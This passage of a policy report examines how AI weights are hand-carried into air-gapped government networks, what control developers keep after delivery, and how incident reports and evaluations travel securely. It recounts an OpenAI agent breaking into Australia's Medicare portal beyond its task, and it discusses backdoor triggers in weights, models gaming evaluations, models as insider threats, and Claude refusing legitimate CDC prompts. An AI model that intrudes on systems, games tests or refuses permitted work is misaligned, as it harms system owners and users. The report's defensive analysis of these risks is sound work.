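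Encrypting the weights on a drive doesn't stop an interceptor from altering the drive's electronics. A numbered seal might reveal that the package was opened, but these interceptors work at their own premises and have far longer than the few minutes that most seals withstood in tests. A trusted courier who keeps the case in sight prevents secret diversion in the freight system, but a state can still seize the case openly. A developer can buy a few blank drives over the counter in different shops, but can't buy a rack of accelerators that way.

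### What the usual measures would have done

The table gives judgements based on the published facts of each case.

| Case | Encryption | Split keys | Two-person rule | Numbered seals | Better ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker's key lists | No help, as he sold the keys | Would prevent one person selling a usable key | Would probably prevent it | Might reveal that he opened a future list early | No help, as the originals stayed in place |
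| Manning's discs | No help, as she had permission to read the files | No help, as analysts needed daily access | Would probably prevent it if it covered disc writing | No help | Would reveal it if someone read the log |
| Child-benefit discs | Would make the loss almost harmless | Little extra help | Might prevent it | No help | Would reveal it sooner |
| Los Alamos drives, 2000 | Would protect against outsiders | Would limit what one insider could read | Would probably prevent it | Might reveal that someone used the drives | Might reveal who took them |
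| Los Alamos discs, 2004 | No help | No help | Might prevent the false entry | No help | Would prevent it |
| Conference CD-ROM | No help | No help | No help | Might reveal it | No help |
| Shipped network equipment | No help | No help | Might prevent it if two people escorted the shipment | Might reveal it | Might reveal a delay |

The two-person rule would have helped in more of these cases than any other measure, but there is little measured evidence that it works in practice. The US Navy adopted it for cipher material after Walker's arrest. In a reader comment on a post by Schneier (2005), a man who said he had worked under the new system wrote that most safes for cipher material had become a safe within a safe, with one group of staff knowing the outer combination and another the inner one. He called the result a "scheduling nightmare". The comment is unverified, but the scheduling difficulty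 is easy to calculate.

If each person is at work 80% of the time, independently of the others, the safe can be opened 64% of the time with one person in each group, 92% with two and 98% with three. But each added person is another potential target for a bribe. A small company with two trusted custodians will be tempted to let one of them know both combinations, which removes the protection even though the written procedure stays the same.

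Rules for keys have also hindered the work they protect. *The Communications Security Material System*, a Marine Corps University paper, argues that differences in policies, procedures and attitudes caused many problems for the Marine Corps during the 1990–91 Gulf War, and fewer for the Army. It calls for a more usable system. At Los Alamos, Baker and Hamilton found so many rules that they feared needless confusion. Some employees could not run programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks and, presumably, nobody was allowed to leave the computer unattended.

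Staff have a reason to work around such rules. Baker and Hamilton recommended consulting the people who must follow a procedure before changing it. Smith wanted simpler procedures, and wanted commanders to be held accountable for violations. An organisation that moves weights four times a year can use a demanding procedure without interrupting daily work. Staff may forget a procedure they use so rarely, but a rehearsal before each delivery would help.

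Inventories sometimes work as intended. In June 2004, Sandia counted all its classified removable media and found a floppy disk missing. Sandia Labs (2004) says staff reported it immediately. The laboratory knew about its loss far sooner than Los Alamos had known about its own in 2000, although the count did not prevent or explain the loss.

### Insiders and logs on a network

After each failure, reviewers tended to recommend a different channel. After Walker compromised radio communications, Smith suggested investigating officer couriers and fibre-optic landlines for particularly sensitive messages. After Los Alamos lost drives that its emergency team carried, Baker and Hamilton suggested secure telecommunications for field deployments. These suggestions are reasonable in each case, but they are not evidence that one channel is safer overall.

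Networks also depend on insiders. Walker, a disloyal custodian, stole the paper keys to an encrypted network that the Navy operated. A modern link uses a new key for each session, so there is no monthly list to steal, but it still relies on its administrators, and its equipment may have travelled through the same freight system as the routers that the NSA altered.

After a failure, the network's main advantage is that computers can record each login, search and download. Prosecutors could use such logs to show what Manning had taken. Nobody could show whether the Los Alamos drives had been copied, because copying a drive on another computer leaves no entry in the vault's records. At HMRC, Poynter's team could reconstruct from emails and interviews how staff came to send the discs, but there was no record of the parcel's movements.

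Logs didn't stop Manning, and an administrator with enough access can delete or alter them. Keeping a second copy under someone else's control makes tampering harder. A hand-carried transfer can get some of the benefit of logging if the computers at both ends automatically record when they wrote and read the drive, but what happens to the drive in between must still be taken on trust.

### Whom a courier adds and whom a courier replaces

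Using a courier increases the number of people who must be trusted if everyone who already had access keeps it. This happens when the destination stays on the network. The administrators can still reach the weights, and the courier and whoever packs and receives the drive can also lose or copy the encrypted file. It also happens when an organisation sends a key by hand but keeps another copy on its email server.

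If the owner disconnects the destination and relies on a courier, remote administrators and a supplier's support staff can no longer reach it from outside. Some of them may then have to visit the site, where guards can check their equipment and a colleague can watch them. A courier can also replace strangers who would otherwise handle the shipment. An unknown number of postal workers handled HMRC's parcel, which one named employee could have carried by train.

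The trust a courier needs depends on what they carry. A courier with an encrypted drive and no key can do little more than lose the shipment, as HMRC's postal service did. A courier who also has the key is in Walker's position. Walker's courier status also suggests that guards should not treat authorisation to carry secrets as permission to leave with anything in the bag. Someone at the door can check the contents against a list that another person prepared.

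### No count of safe deliveries

These cases, like the known break-ins to isolated networks, don't show how often failures occur, because nobody has published how many drives, discs and key lists arrived safely over the same years. The loss of HMRC's two discs, for example, doesn't show whether its internal post lost one parcel in a hundred or one in a million. Some failures also stay hidden for years. Walker spied for nearly 18 years before his arrest, and the alteration of the conference disc took more than five years to become public.

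A developer can keep count of its own delivery failures, but a short run of successes is weak evidence that the failure rate is low. Twenty deliveries without a known failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 deliveries in a row without a failure, or about 75 years at four deliveries a year.

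## How AI models have been carried into isolated government networks

The public record of AI model deliveries is even thinner. It contains a detailed description of only one hand-carried transfer, at Los Alamos, and several announcements that a model is running, or will run, on a classified network.

### The delivery to Los Alamos

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer inaugurated the year before. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*, OpenAI would work with Microsoft on the installation and expected to use o1 or another o-series model.

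By the time the briefcases arrived under armed guard in May, the model was o3. Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos National Laboratory for Vox in January 2026, writes that scientists first used it for a wide range of research. In August the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network for weapons research. The date is slightly uncertain because the laboratory said on 28 August only that the move had happened "earlier this year".

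If Keating's order of events is right, OpenAI delivered the weights by courier to Venado before the laboratory connected that computer to a classified network. This meant no new drive had to be connected to the classified network, but anything else people had loaded onto Venado during its first year also entered the network, unless staff wiped or checked the machine first. Neither account mentions such a check.

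The move interrupted several research projects. In its first year, Venado had supported work on materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid. Los Alamos says it had always planned to move the machine, so OpenAI's model was not the only reason for the interruption. Keating says the interrupted research is a big reason for two new supercomputers planned for summer 2026, one for weapons research and one for less classified science.

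The main expense of isolating a large model is a supercomputer that nobody else can use. A supercomputer can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and now lasts three to five years. If one costs $200 million and lasts four years, it costs $50 million a year, far more than an armed escort.

### What the account of the briefcases leaves out

The published accounts omit most of what someone would need to judge the security of the delivery:

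- whether OpenAI encrypted the weights, and with what kind of key
- who carried the key, and by what route
- how many copies travelled, and what each briefcase held
- whether anyone returned, wiped or destroyed the drives
- whether OpenAI can require the laboratory to delete the weights, or check that it has

OpenAI hasn't published the size of o3, but one pocket-sized drive can hold 2 TB. The extra briefcases may have held a spare copy, part of the file, the key, or other equipment. A spare copy protects against a broken drive, but it is also a second copy that could be stolen.

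Los Alamos has lost track of classified drives before, so it matters what happened to these drives. But destroying them would not remove any copies on Venado. Venado has 2,560 combined processors that each include an AI accelerator. At 80 GB of memory per accelerator, a conservative figure for this type, they could hold about 100 copies of a 2 TB model at once. An operator serving many users may well load several copies and probably keeps another in storage.

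Vox is the only source for the account of the journey. The laboratory's announcement confirms that o3 ran on Venado but doesn't mention couriers. Vox's parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI, and the article discloses this and states that its reporting is independent. There is no particular reason to doubt the story, but one delivery without a known failure is almost no evidence of how secure the method is.

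The guards and locks deter robbery, but we can infer little from them about OpenAI's defences against bribery or a break-in at either end of the journey. OpenAI may have had good protection against both and chosen not to describe it. The case shows that a leading developer was willing to let a recent model leave its own computers, and that hand delivery was practical for a single installation.

### Isolated clouds

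Los Alamos runs the model on its own supercomputer. Other agencies use a cloud company's service that is separated from the public version. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had made GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. The model could read users' files but did not learn from them, which kept secrets out of its weights. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that can run in the customer's building, and in 2025 it began offering its Gemini models on that version.

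In May 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies will deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Impact levels classify cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may handle.

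| Level | Data |
|---|---|
| Impact Level 5 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret |
| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to secret |
| Impact Level 7 | Top secret and other highly sensitive information |

News reports disagree about how highly classified Impact Level 7 is, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it a "semi-official term". DW says that networks at both levels handle information up to secret, while DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) puts Level 7 at top secret. DefenseScoop is probably right, since it specialises in defence technology and Breaking Defense also describes Level 7 as covering the most highly classified systems.

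An outsider can't tell from an impact level whether a network is strictly air-gapped. The Pentagon's classified networks had limited connections to the internet when agent.btz infected them in 2008. A classified network may also span many sites, each with its own users and administrators.

The announcement is also weak evidence that any weights had moved. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still finalising details and that the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all of them were already authorised for classified networks. The 1.3 million users mentioned in the announcement are on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work.

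### Carried drives or approved gateways

Los Alamos is the only one of these US government deployments with a public account of how the weights arrived. According to the Pentagon's announcement, the eight companies will "provide resources" for deployment, which could mean a drive, a data diode, a cross-domain solution or a new rack of servers with the model already installed.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract for classified work, announced in February, under which OpenAI's models run only in a cloud. OpenAI says it will run and update classifiers, programs that flag prohibited uses, in that cloud. Frequent updates would need a regular route in, such as an inspecting gateway or an inward diode, though cleared staff could also load them from approved media. The model weights change less often and could arrive by courier. One deployment may therefore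 use a carried drive for the model and a gateway for everything else, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

Some of the new models may not need to be kept secret in transit. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the new suppliers include open-source ones. If anyone can download a model's weights, guarding them against theft is pointless. The recipient still needs to check the signature and scan the files. Secrecy matters again if the military fine-tunes the model on classified data.

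### What the developer keeps after delivery

Much of the public information about control of a model after delivery comes from a lawsuit. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security users. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. The order lists three kinds of protection on the commercial version of Claude, each of which changes differently when the model moves to a government system.

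| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to behave reliably | Part of the weights | Any such training travels with the weights |
| Monitoring | Can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | A contract, backed by monitoring | A contract only, which Anthropic can't enforce technically |

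Anthropic said in a filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model. If it discovers a serious flaw, it can warn the customer and offer a replacement, but the customer decides whether to stop using the old version. Anthropic also offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems. Without access to those systems, it would have to rely on the Pentagon's assurance that every copy was gone.

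These facts come largely from statements by Anthropic's own staff, but they are more credible than an ordinary company announcement because the government had a strong motive to contest them and ultimately did not. Early outside accounts were less reliable. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi (2026) wrote that Claude Gov's monitoring could refuse requests and that Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. The court record contradicts the claim about refusals, and according to that record, Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

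OpenAI says it has kept more control. It will run its own safety software in the classified cloud, and cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers will be involved. It says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, such as mass domestic surveillance. If this works as described, isolation alone need not stop a developer from monitoring its model, and the cause can instead be who operates the computers.

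Outsiders can't check the claim. US Senator Warren (2026) complained in a July letter to the defense secretary that the Pentagon had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of the eight agreements. She requested the full contracts and asked whether OpenAI's terms in May matched those in February.

OpenAI's arrangement also adds security risks, since any software update could carry malicious code and any cleared engineer could misuse their access. An engineer who sees a prohibited use may be forbidden to describe it to colleagues who lack clearance. Those colleagues would have to rely on the engineer's judgement.

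### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The lawsuit began with a disagreement over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered unsafe uses of Claude. On 27 February and 3 March 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

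In its written justification, the government assumed that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already running on national security systems. It later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic's public criticism showed the company could not be trusted to protect the integrity of its models.

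Part of this worry remains even when the developer has no access after delivery. Anthropic trains the next version, and a developer that wanted to sabotage a customer could plant a hidden trigger in the weights before signing them. An air gap wouldn't stop the customer from installing those weights. Anthropic points out that the Pentagon can test models before using them, but tests could easily miss a trigger. The same is true of every supplier, so this is an argument against Anthropic in particular only if there is some reason to suspect it more than others.

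In her ruling of 27 August, the judge found no such reason and wrote that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that officials kept negotiating with the company after calling it a danger, and said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The government's supporters place more emphasis on dependence. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge underestimated the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer could reasonably worry that a model will refuse a request in the middle of an operation, or that the supplier will withhold the next version. Refusals can be trained into the weights, so a model can refuse even without a connection to its developer. Users can also become dependent quickly. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos,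 told Vox he was surprised how fast users there came to depend on a model.

The legal outcome is still open. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to pause a separate designation. MeriTalk quotes the court's concern about judges managing how the military obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the Washington case was continuing and that the government would probably appeal the California ruling. Neither court's decision gives Anthropic technical control over a delivered model. A developer that wants that control has to arrange it before handing over the weights, for example by keeping its own cleared staff at the site or requiring a new licence key every few months. An expiring key would reduce the danger of a stolen copy, but the customer would risk the model stopping during a crisis.

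### Updates and incidents inside the network

Problems with a model are easier to fix when it runs on a connected network. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

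On an isolated network, someone would first have to get the complaint out, perhaps after a security review of the prompts, and the correction would have to wait for the next delivery. If deliveries arrive every three months, a correction that is ready at a random time waits six weeks on average. If the site then tests each new version for a month, users still have the fault for about ten weeks after the developer has fixed it. The site could arrange an extra delivery if it and the developer agree that the fault is serious.

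Developers will never learn of some faults. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in a million requests, and an isolated site sends it ten million requests a month. The site's users will encounter the error about ten times a month, but the developer won't know unless someone reports it. Other customers may be running the same faulty model. The risk scores that Claude Gov records could help investigators inside the government, but they don't help Anthropic improve the next version.

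The site can often report a fault without revealing secrets. A cleared employee can try to reproduce it with unclassified prompts, then send out those prompts with the model's version number and a description of the error. The report fits on a page, so a reviewer can read all of it before it leaves the site. OpenAI planned for cleared researchers to review uses of its models at the national laboratories, and they would be well suited to this work. But a fault that appears only with classified data may be impossible to reproduce outside, and the people who know about it may have no duty to report it. A developer that doesn't know about an incident can't report it, even where the law requires developers to report incidents.

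## How evaluation results and incident reports travel

The EU and three US states have written rules that require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. The rules set detailed deadlines but contain little about how a developer should protect a report on its way to the authorities.

### Who must report, and how fast

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act. The Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports.

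California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours in the text published by the New York State Senate. Illinois' SB 315 also allows 72 hours, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

| Rules | Recipient | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
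| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | 24 hours, to the police or a public safety agency |

California's law is already in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives the same date for Illinois, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the main duties of large developers begin a year later.

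A reporting deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. California's deadline runs from discovery of the incident, and the EU Code's from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In New York, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it can't extend the deadline by putting off its own conclusion.

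Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident in California only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York uses the same wording. If someone stole a drive full of weights from a courier, the developer would probably not have to tell either state until someone was hurt or killed. The EU Code, however, lists theft of weights among the serious breaches with a five-day reporting deadline.

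First reports can be short. New York and California ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Under the EU Code, developers report more, including the chain of events and their response, but they can note what they don't yet know. They then update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

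A page of text could arrive by any route within these deadlines. A six-hour courier trip uses about 8% of a 72-hour deadline, or a quarter of a 24-hour one. The choice of channel should therefore depend on security and how soon the recipient needs to act.

### What the rules require of the channel

On its page for the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's Office of Emergency Services links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially submit incident reports and risk summaries. The office calls the portal "secure" but doesn't explain how it protects submissions. It also offers a QR code for the portal, but saving the address in advance is safer for developers because a forger can print a QR code that leads somewhere else.

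The portal goes further than the law requires. The statutory text published by Counsel Stack requires California to provide a confidential way to submit summaries of risks from internal use, but the provision on incident reports only lists what the reports must contain.

New York's act has a similar gap. The state must take "all reasonable precautions" to protect reports about internal use from unauthorised access, but this duty does not clearly cover reports of incidents involving products the public uses. The act exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but that does not protect them from unauthorised access.

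Developers and the public will report incidents through the same New York mechanism. The state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's, so it needs a reliable way to tell them apart. Otherwise a clerk could leave a genuine warning unread or treat a forgery as urgent. The act doesn't require a digital signature, but each large developer must register three contacts, and an official who doubts a report could phone one of them.

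In Illinois, large developers will also need an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the lead auditor must sign the report and the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The state receives only the redacted version. Redaction keeps the most sensitive findings off the channel, but officials reading the report can't judge whether the developer removed too much. The auditor's signature must be digital to reveal later changes to the file.

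The EU Code's commitment on serious incidents does not require encryption or a secure channel for incident reports, although a report may describe a flaw that attackers can still use. The Code is stricter about other kinds of information. Signatories must encrypt unreleased weights in transit with at least 256-bit security. They must give the AI Office their safety report on each model through a public link or a "sufficiently secure channel" that the office specifies. They must also provide secure channels for outsiders to report security flaws.

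Reports also need protection after they arrive. An authority that collects incident reports from every large developer is an attractive target for attackers, and even a slow leak can expose a short report in minutes. New York may forward reports to other government bodies at its discretion, which creates more copies. Officials can reduce the risk by forwarding only a short warning and keeping the technical details in one place.

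### Reporting an incident while the intruder is listening

An intruder who reads a company's email can learn which computers the security staff have examined, then move to others or delete evidence. For this reason, NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) advised response teams to prepare several ways to communicate, including out-of-band methods such as meeting in person or using paper. NIST replaced the guide in 2025, but the reason for the advice still holds.

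Attackers do look for such messages, as Microsoft found. In January 2024 the company disclosed that a Russian state group had broken into its corporate email by guessing the password of an old test account in late November 2023. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January. The group read the emails of senior managers and of security, legal and other staff. Microsoft's investigation indicated that the group had first looked for information about itself. In March Microsoft said the group was trying to use passwords and other secrets found in the emails, including some that customers had sent.

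An out-of-band channel can't protect messages that people sent before they knew about the intruder. It would have protected Microsoft's discussions after the discovery, and customers would have lost less if they had sent their passwords by another route. The case is therefore good evidence of what attackers want from email, but weaker evidence of how much a separate channel would have helped.

Staff have to set up the separate channel before an incident, because if they arrange it by email during one, the intruder can read the new phone numbers. A small company can keep a printed list of numbers and a few phones that don't use its normal login system. For a report to a regulator, a clean computer matters as much as a secure portal, because an intruder on the sender's laptop can read the report as the sender types it.

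An AI developer may also suspect that the intruder is its own model. The EU Code counts AI models among possible insider threats. If a company's AI agents can search its email and chat, staff investigating one of those agents need a channel that none of the agents can read, which may rule out phones with an AI assistant installed.

### Files, remote access or a reading room

Evaluators need to see sensitive material before they can report anything. A developer can send them files, give them remote access to its computers, or bring them to a guarded room. The EU Code permits arrangements for outside testing after a model's release, including access over the internet, access on the developer's premises, and developer-supplied hardware.

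| | Files sent to the evaluator | Remote access | Secure reading room |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can examine | Whatever the developer sends, with the evaluator's own tools | Whatever the interface allows | Possibly the full weights and records, on the host's computers |
| Main security risk | Someone steals or leaks the evaluator's copy | Someone misuses an account, or copies data through the connection | A visitor remembers secrets or smuggles in a device |
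| Main risk to the audit | Missing files | The interface may hide important behaviour | Slow work, and the host may control what leaves |

Sending files works well for scores and ordinary logs, since the parties can encrypt and sign them, but sending weights creates another complete copy, which could leak. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, writing on the forum LessWrong, point to two leaks. A 70-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral leaked in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of another company that had received it. Meta's LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan a week after Meta announced it. They acknowledge that neither leak came specifically from an audit, but an evaluator who holds the weights could leak them in the same way.

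Remote access lets evaluators test a model while its weights stay with the developer. However, Volkov and colleagues consider this access too weak for a good audit if evaluators can only type questions and read answers. Such tests can easily miss behaviour that appears only with unusual inputs. Research into a model's inner workings is almost impossible without gradients, which show how changing each weight would change the output. The EU Code therefore calls for deeper access where appropriate, including the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety restrictions.

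Remote evaluators also reveal their questions to the developer, which can study them and train its next model to do well on them. The Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluation without the evaluator's express permission, but the evaluator usually can't check whether the developer complies.

Confidential computing, described earlier, might protect both sides. The developer sends an encrypted model to a protected processor, the evaluator sends encrypted questions, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, has piloted such an arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. A successful pilot shows that the software can work, but the secrets may still be exposed to whoever owns the building, who has the physical access that the recent attacks on these processors require. A site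 that neither side controls would help, though both would then have to trust its operator.

Volkov and colleagues propose guarded reading rooms where evaluators could work with the full model. The rooms would be modelled on the secure facilities that governments use for secret documents, with shielding against sound and radio signals. Each would also need enough computing power to run a frontier model, or a protected connection to a data centre that has it, which may cost more than building the room.

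The proposal describes the rooms as giving much security for little investment but leaves the costs to later work. It does not settle whether working in them would cut an auditor's productivity by 20%, by half or to a tenth. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Work that takes 20 days in an office would take 25 days with a 20% loss, 40 at half productivity and 200 at a tenth. At the last rate, the developer might have replaced the model before the evaluator finished.

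Volkov and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, a locked-down laptop that has no ports for drives or printers and connects only to the developer's system. An evaluator could still photograph the screen, but at 5,000 characters of data per screen and one picture a second, copying 2 TB would take about 13 years. Software that displayed the data as dense patterns would make copying much faster, so the laptop must also control which programs can draw on the screen. These limits don't protect a summary of dangerous test results, which fits in one photograph.

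In classified testing, the government may have more secrets to protect than the developer, because a realistic test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon needs secret questions. In 2024 Anthropic let the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, test Claude in a top-secret environment. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can draw on cleared specialists elsewhere in their governments for sensitive tests. The developer may then learn only a general result, because the detailed answers are classified too, and this makes faults harder to fix. The EU Code mentions proxy evaluations, which use less sensitive questions in place of classified ones. These questions can be sent by ordinary secure means, but someone with clearance has to check that their results predict those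 of the classified test.

A newer arrangement keeps evaluators inside the company for longer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can notice problems that nobody thought to record. But they will depend on the company for their computers and building passes, so they need their own way to send findings out. If the company reviews every message first, a fixed time limit on the review would at least stop it from withholding a result indefinitely. The EU Code sets such a limit for independent evaluators who test released models. The developer can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

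### OpenAI's notice about a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the breach only when OpenAI wrote to it in September. Emails and text messages later released to the Australian parliament document this incident report unusually well, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out.

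| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell Australia's digital intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
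| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

The portal stayed online for 83 days between the intrusion and the email, 94% of the total time it was online after the intrusion. A better channel could have shortened only the time after the email. Staff began checking the flaw on Monday, 14 September, and took the portal offline at 6 pm on Tuesday. If a phone call had started the same work on Thursday, 10 September, the portal would have been offline by Friday evening, four days earlier.

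OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company blamed the delay between discovery and notification on "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it should have informed those affected much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had learned it is better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

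OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a two-line warning in August, marked as unconfirmed, and let the agency examine its own logs while the investigation continued. Checking first does have some value, because a company that sends out every suspicion will raise false alarms, and recipients may start to ignore its warnings.

The choice of inbox made things worse. The address was a legitimate one for security tips, but staff checked it only once a day, and an email about a foreign company's rogue agent could easily have looked like a hoax. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. A call to a known contact at the agency, followed by a signed report, would have established who was writing, though staff would still have had to test the flaw.

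The email explained that OpenAI's model could make the server carry out instructions without a password, and the portal stayed online for more than five days afterward. Anyone who read the email in that time would have had a useful hint about how to break in. There is no public evidence that anyone did, but a report about an unrepaired flaw ought to be encrypted, with only a request for urgent contact in the unencrypted email.

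The agency also added delays. It rated the incident as low impact, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after the email, when a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute. The cause of the delay doesn't seem to have been technical. Services Australia's security chief wrote that his team had concentrated on checking the incident and limiting the damage. An agreed list of people to call within an hour would have helped more than a courier or a better inbox.

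Reporting rules might not have made much difference either. OpenAI says the agent reached no patient records, and nobody is known to have been hurt, so the break-in would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York. The EU Code covers serious cyberattacks. If this one had qualified, a five-day deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the report forward by 24 days. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which would then have had to warn the Australian government. Australia is considering its own mandatory reporting system, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one.

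### What encryption and couriers can't fix

Encryption would have hidden the Medicare email from eavesdroppers, and a signature would have shown that OpenAI sent it. Neither could have made OpenAI look for the incident sooner or report it in August, or shown that the email listed everything the agent had done. Services Australia reviewed its logs to check whether the email was complete, but a victim can do this only if it kept good logs and knows where to look. Kwon agreed that the agency might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

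The volume of records makes omissions hard to detect. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said that it was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using about 7,000 graphics processors and spending more than $500,000 a day. Fifty petabytes is 25,000 times the size of a 2 TB model. It would take about 15 months to send over a 10 Gbit/s link and would fill 2,500 drives of 20 TB each. A regulator can't realistically receive all of this, so somebody has to choose what to send, or the regulator has to examine the records where they are.

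Random sampling makes it harder for developers to pick only favourable transcripts. The EU Code requires developers to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their safety report, and more if the AI Office asks. Five examples may give a fair impression of ordinary behaviour but will usually miss a rare failure. If one transcript in 100 shows dangerous behaviour, a random sample of five has a 5% chance of including a dangerous one, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The developer shouldn't draw the sample unless someone else can check that the draw was random.

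Another safeguard is a route that bypasses the developer's managers. The Code lets developers arrange for external evaluators to send details of the access and resources they received straight to the AI Office. *EU AI Office opens anonymous reporting channel for AI Act breaches* (2026) describes a tool that lets people who work with a model provider, including employees, report problems anonymously and upload documents to a secure inbox. Here the security of the channel does affect how complete the reporting is, because an employee who fears exposure may say nothing.

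The penalties meant to discourage delay and omission are small for the largest companies. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI spends on two days of its review. New York's limit rises to $3 million for repeated violations. A false report can also damage a company's reputation, but only if someone discovers that it is false.

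## Trials and proposals for parties that distrust each other

No regulator can fine the United States or China the way California can fine a developer for a late or incomplete incident report. If the two governments agreed to limit their AI development, each would have to check the other's claims without exposing its own models. Governments faced this problem with nuclear warheads and spent years building and testing equipment for it.

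### Two fears about one machine

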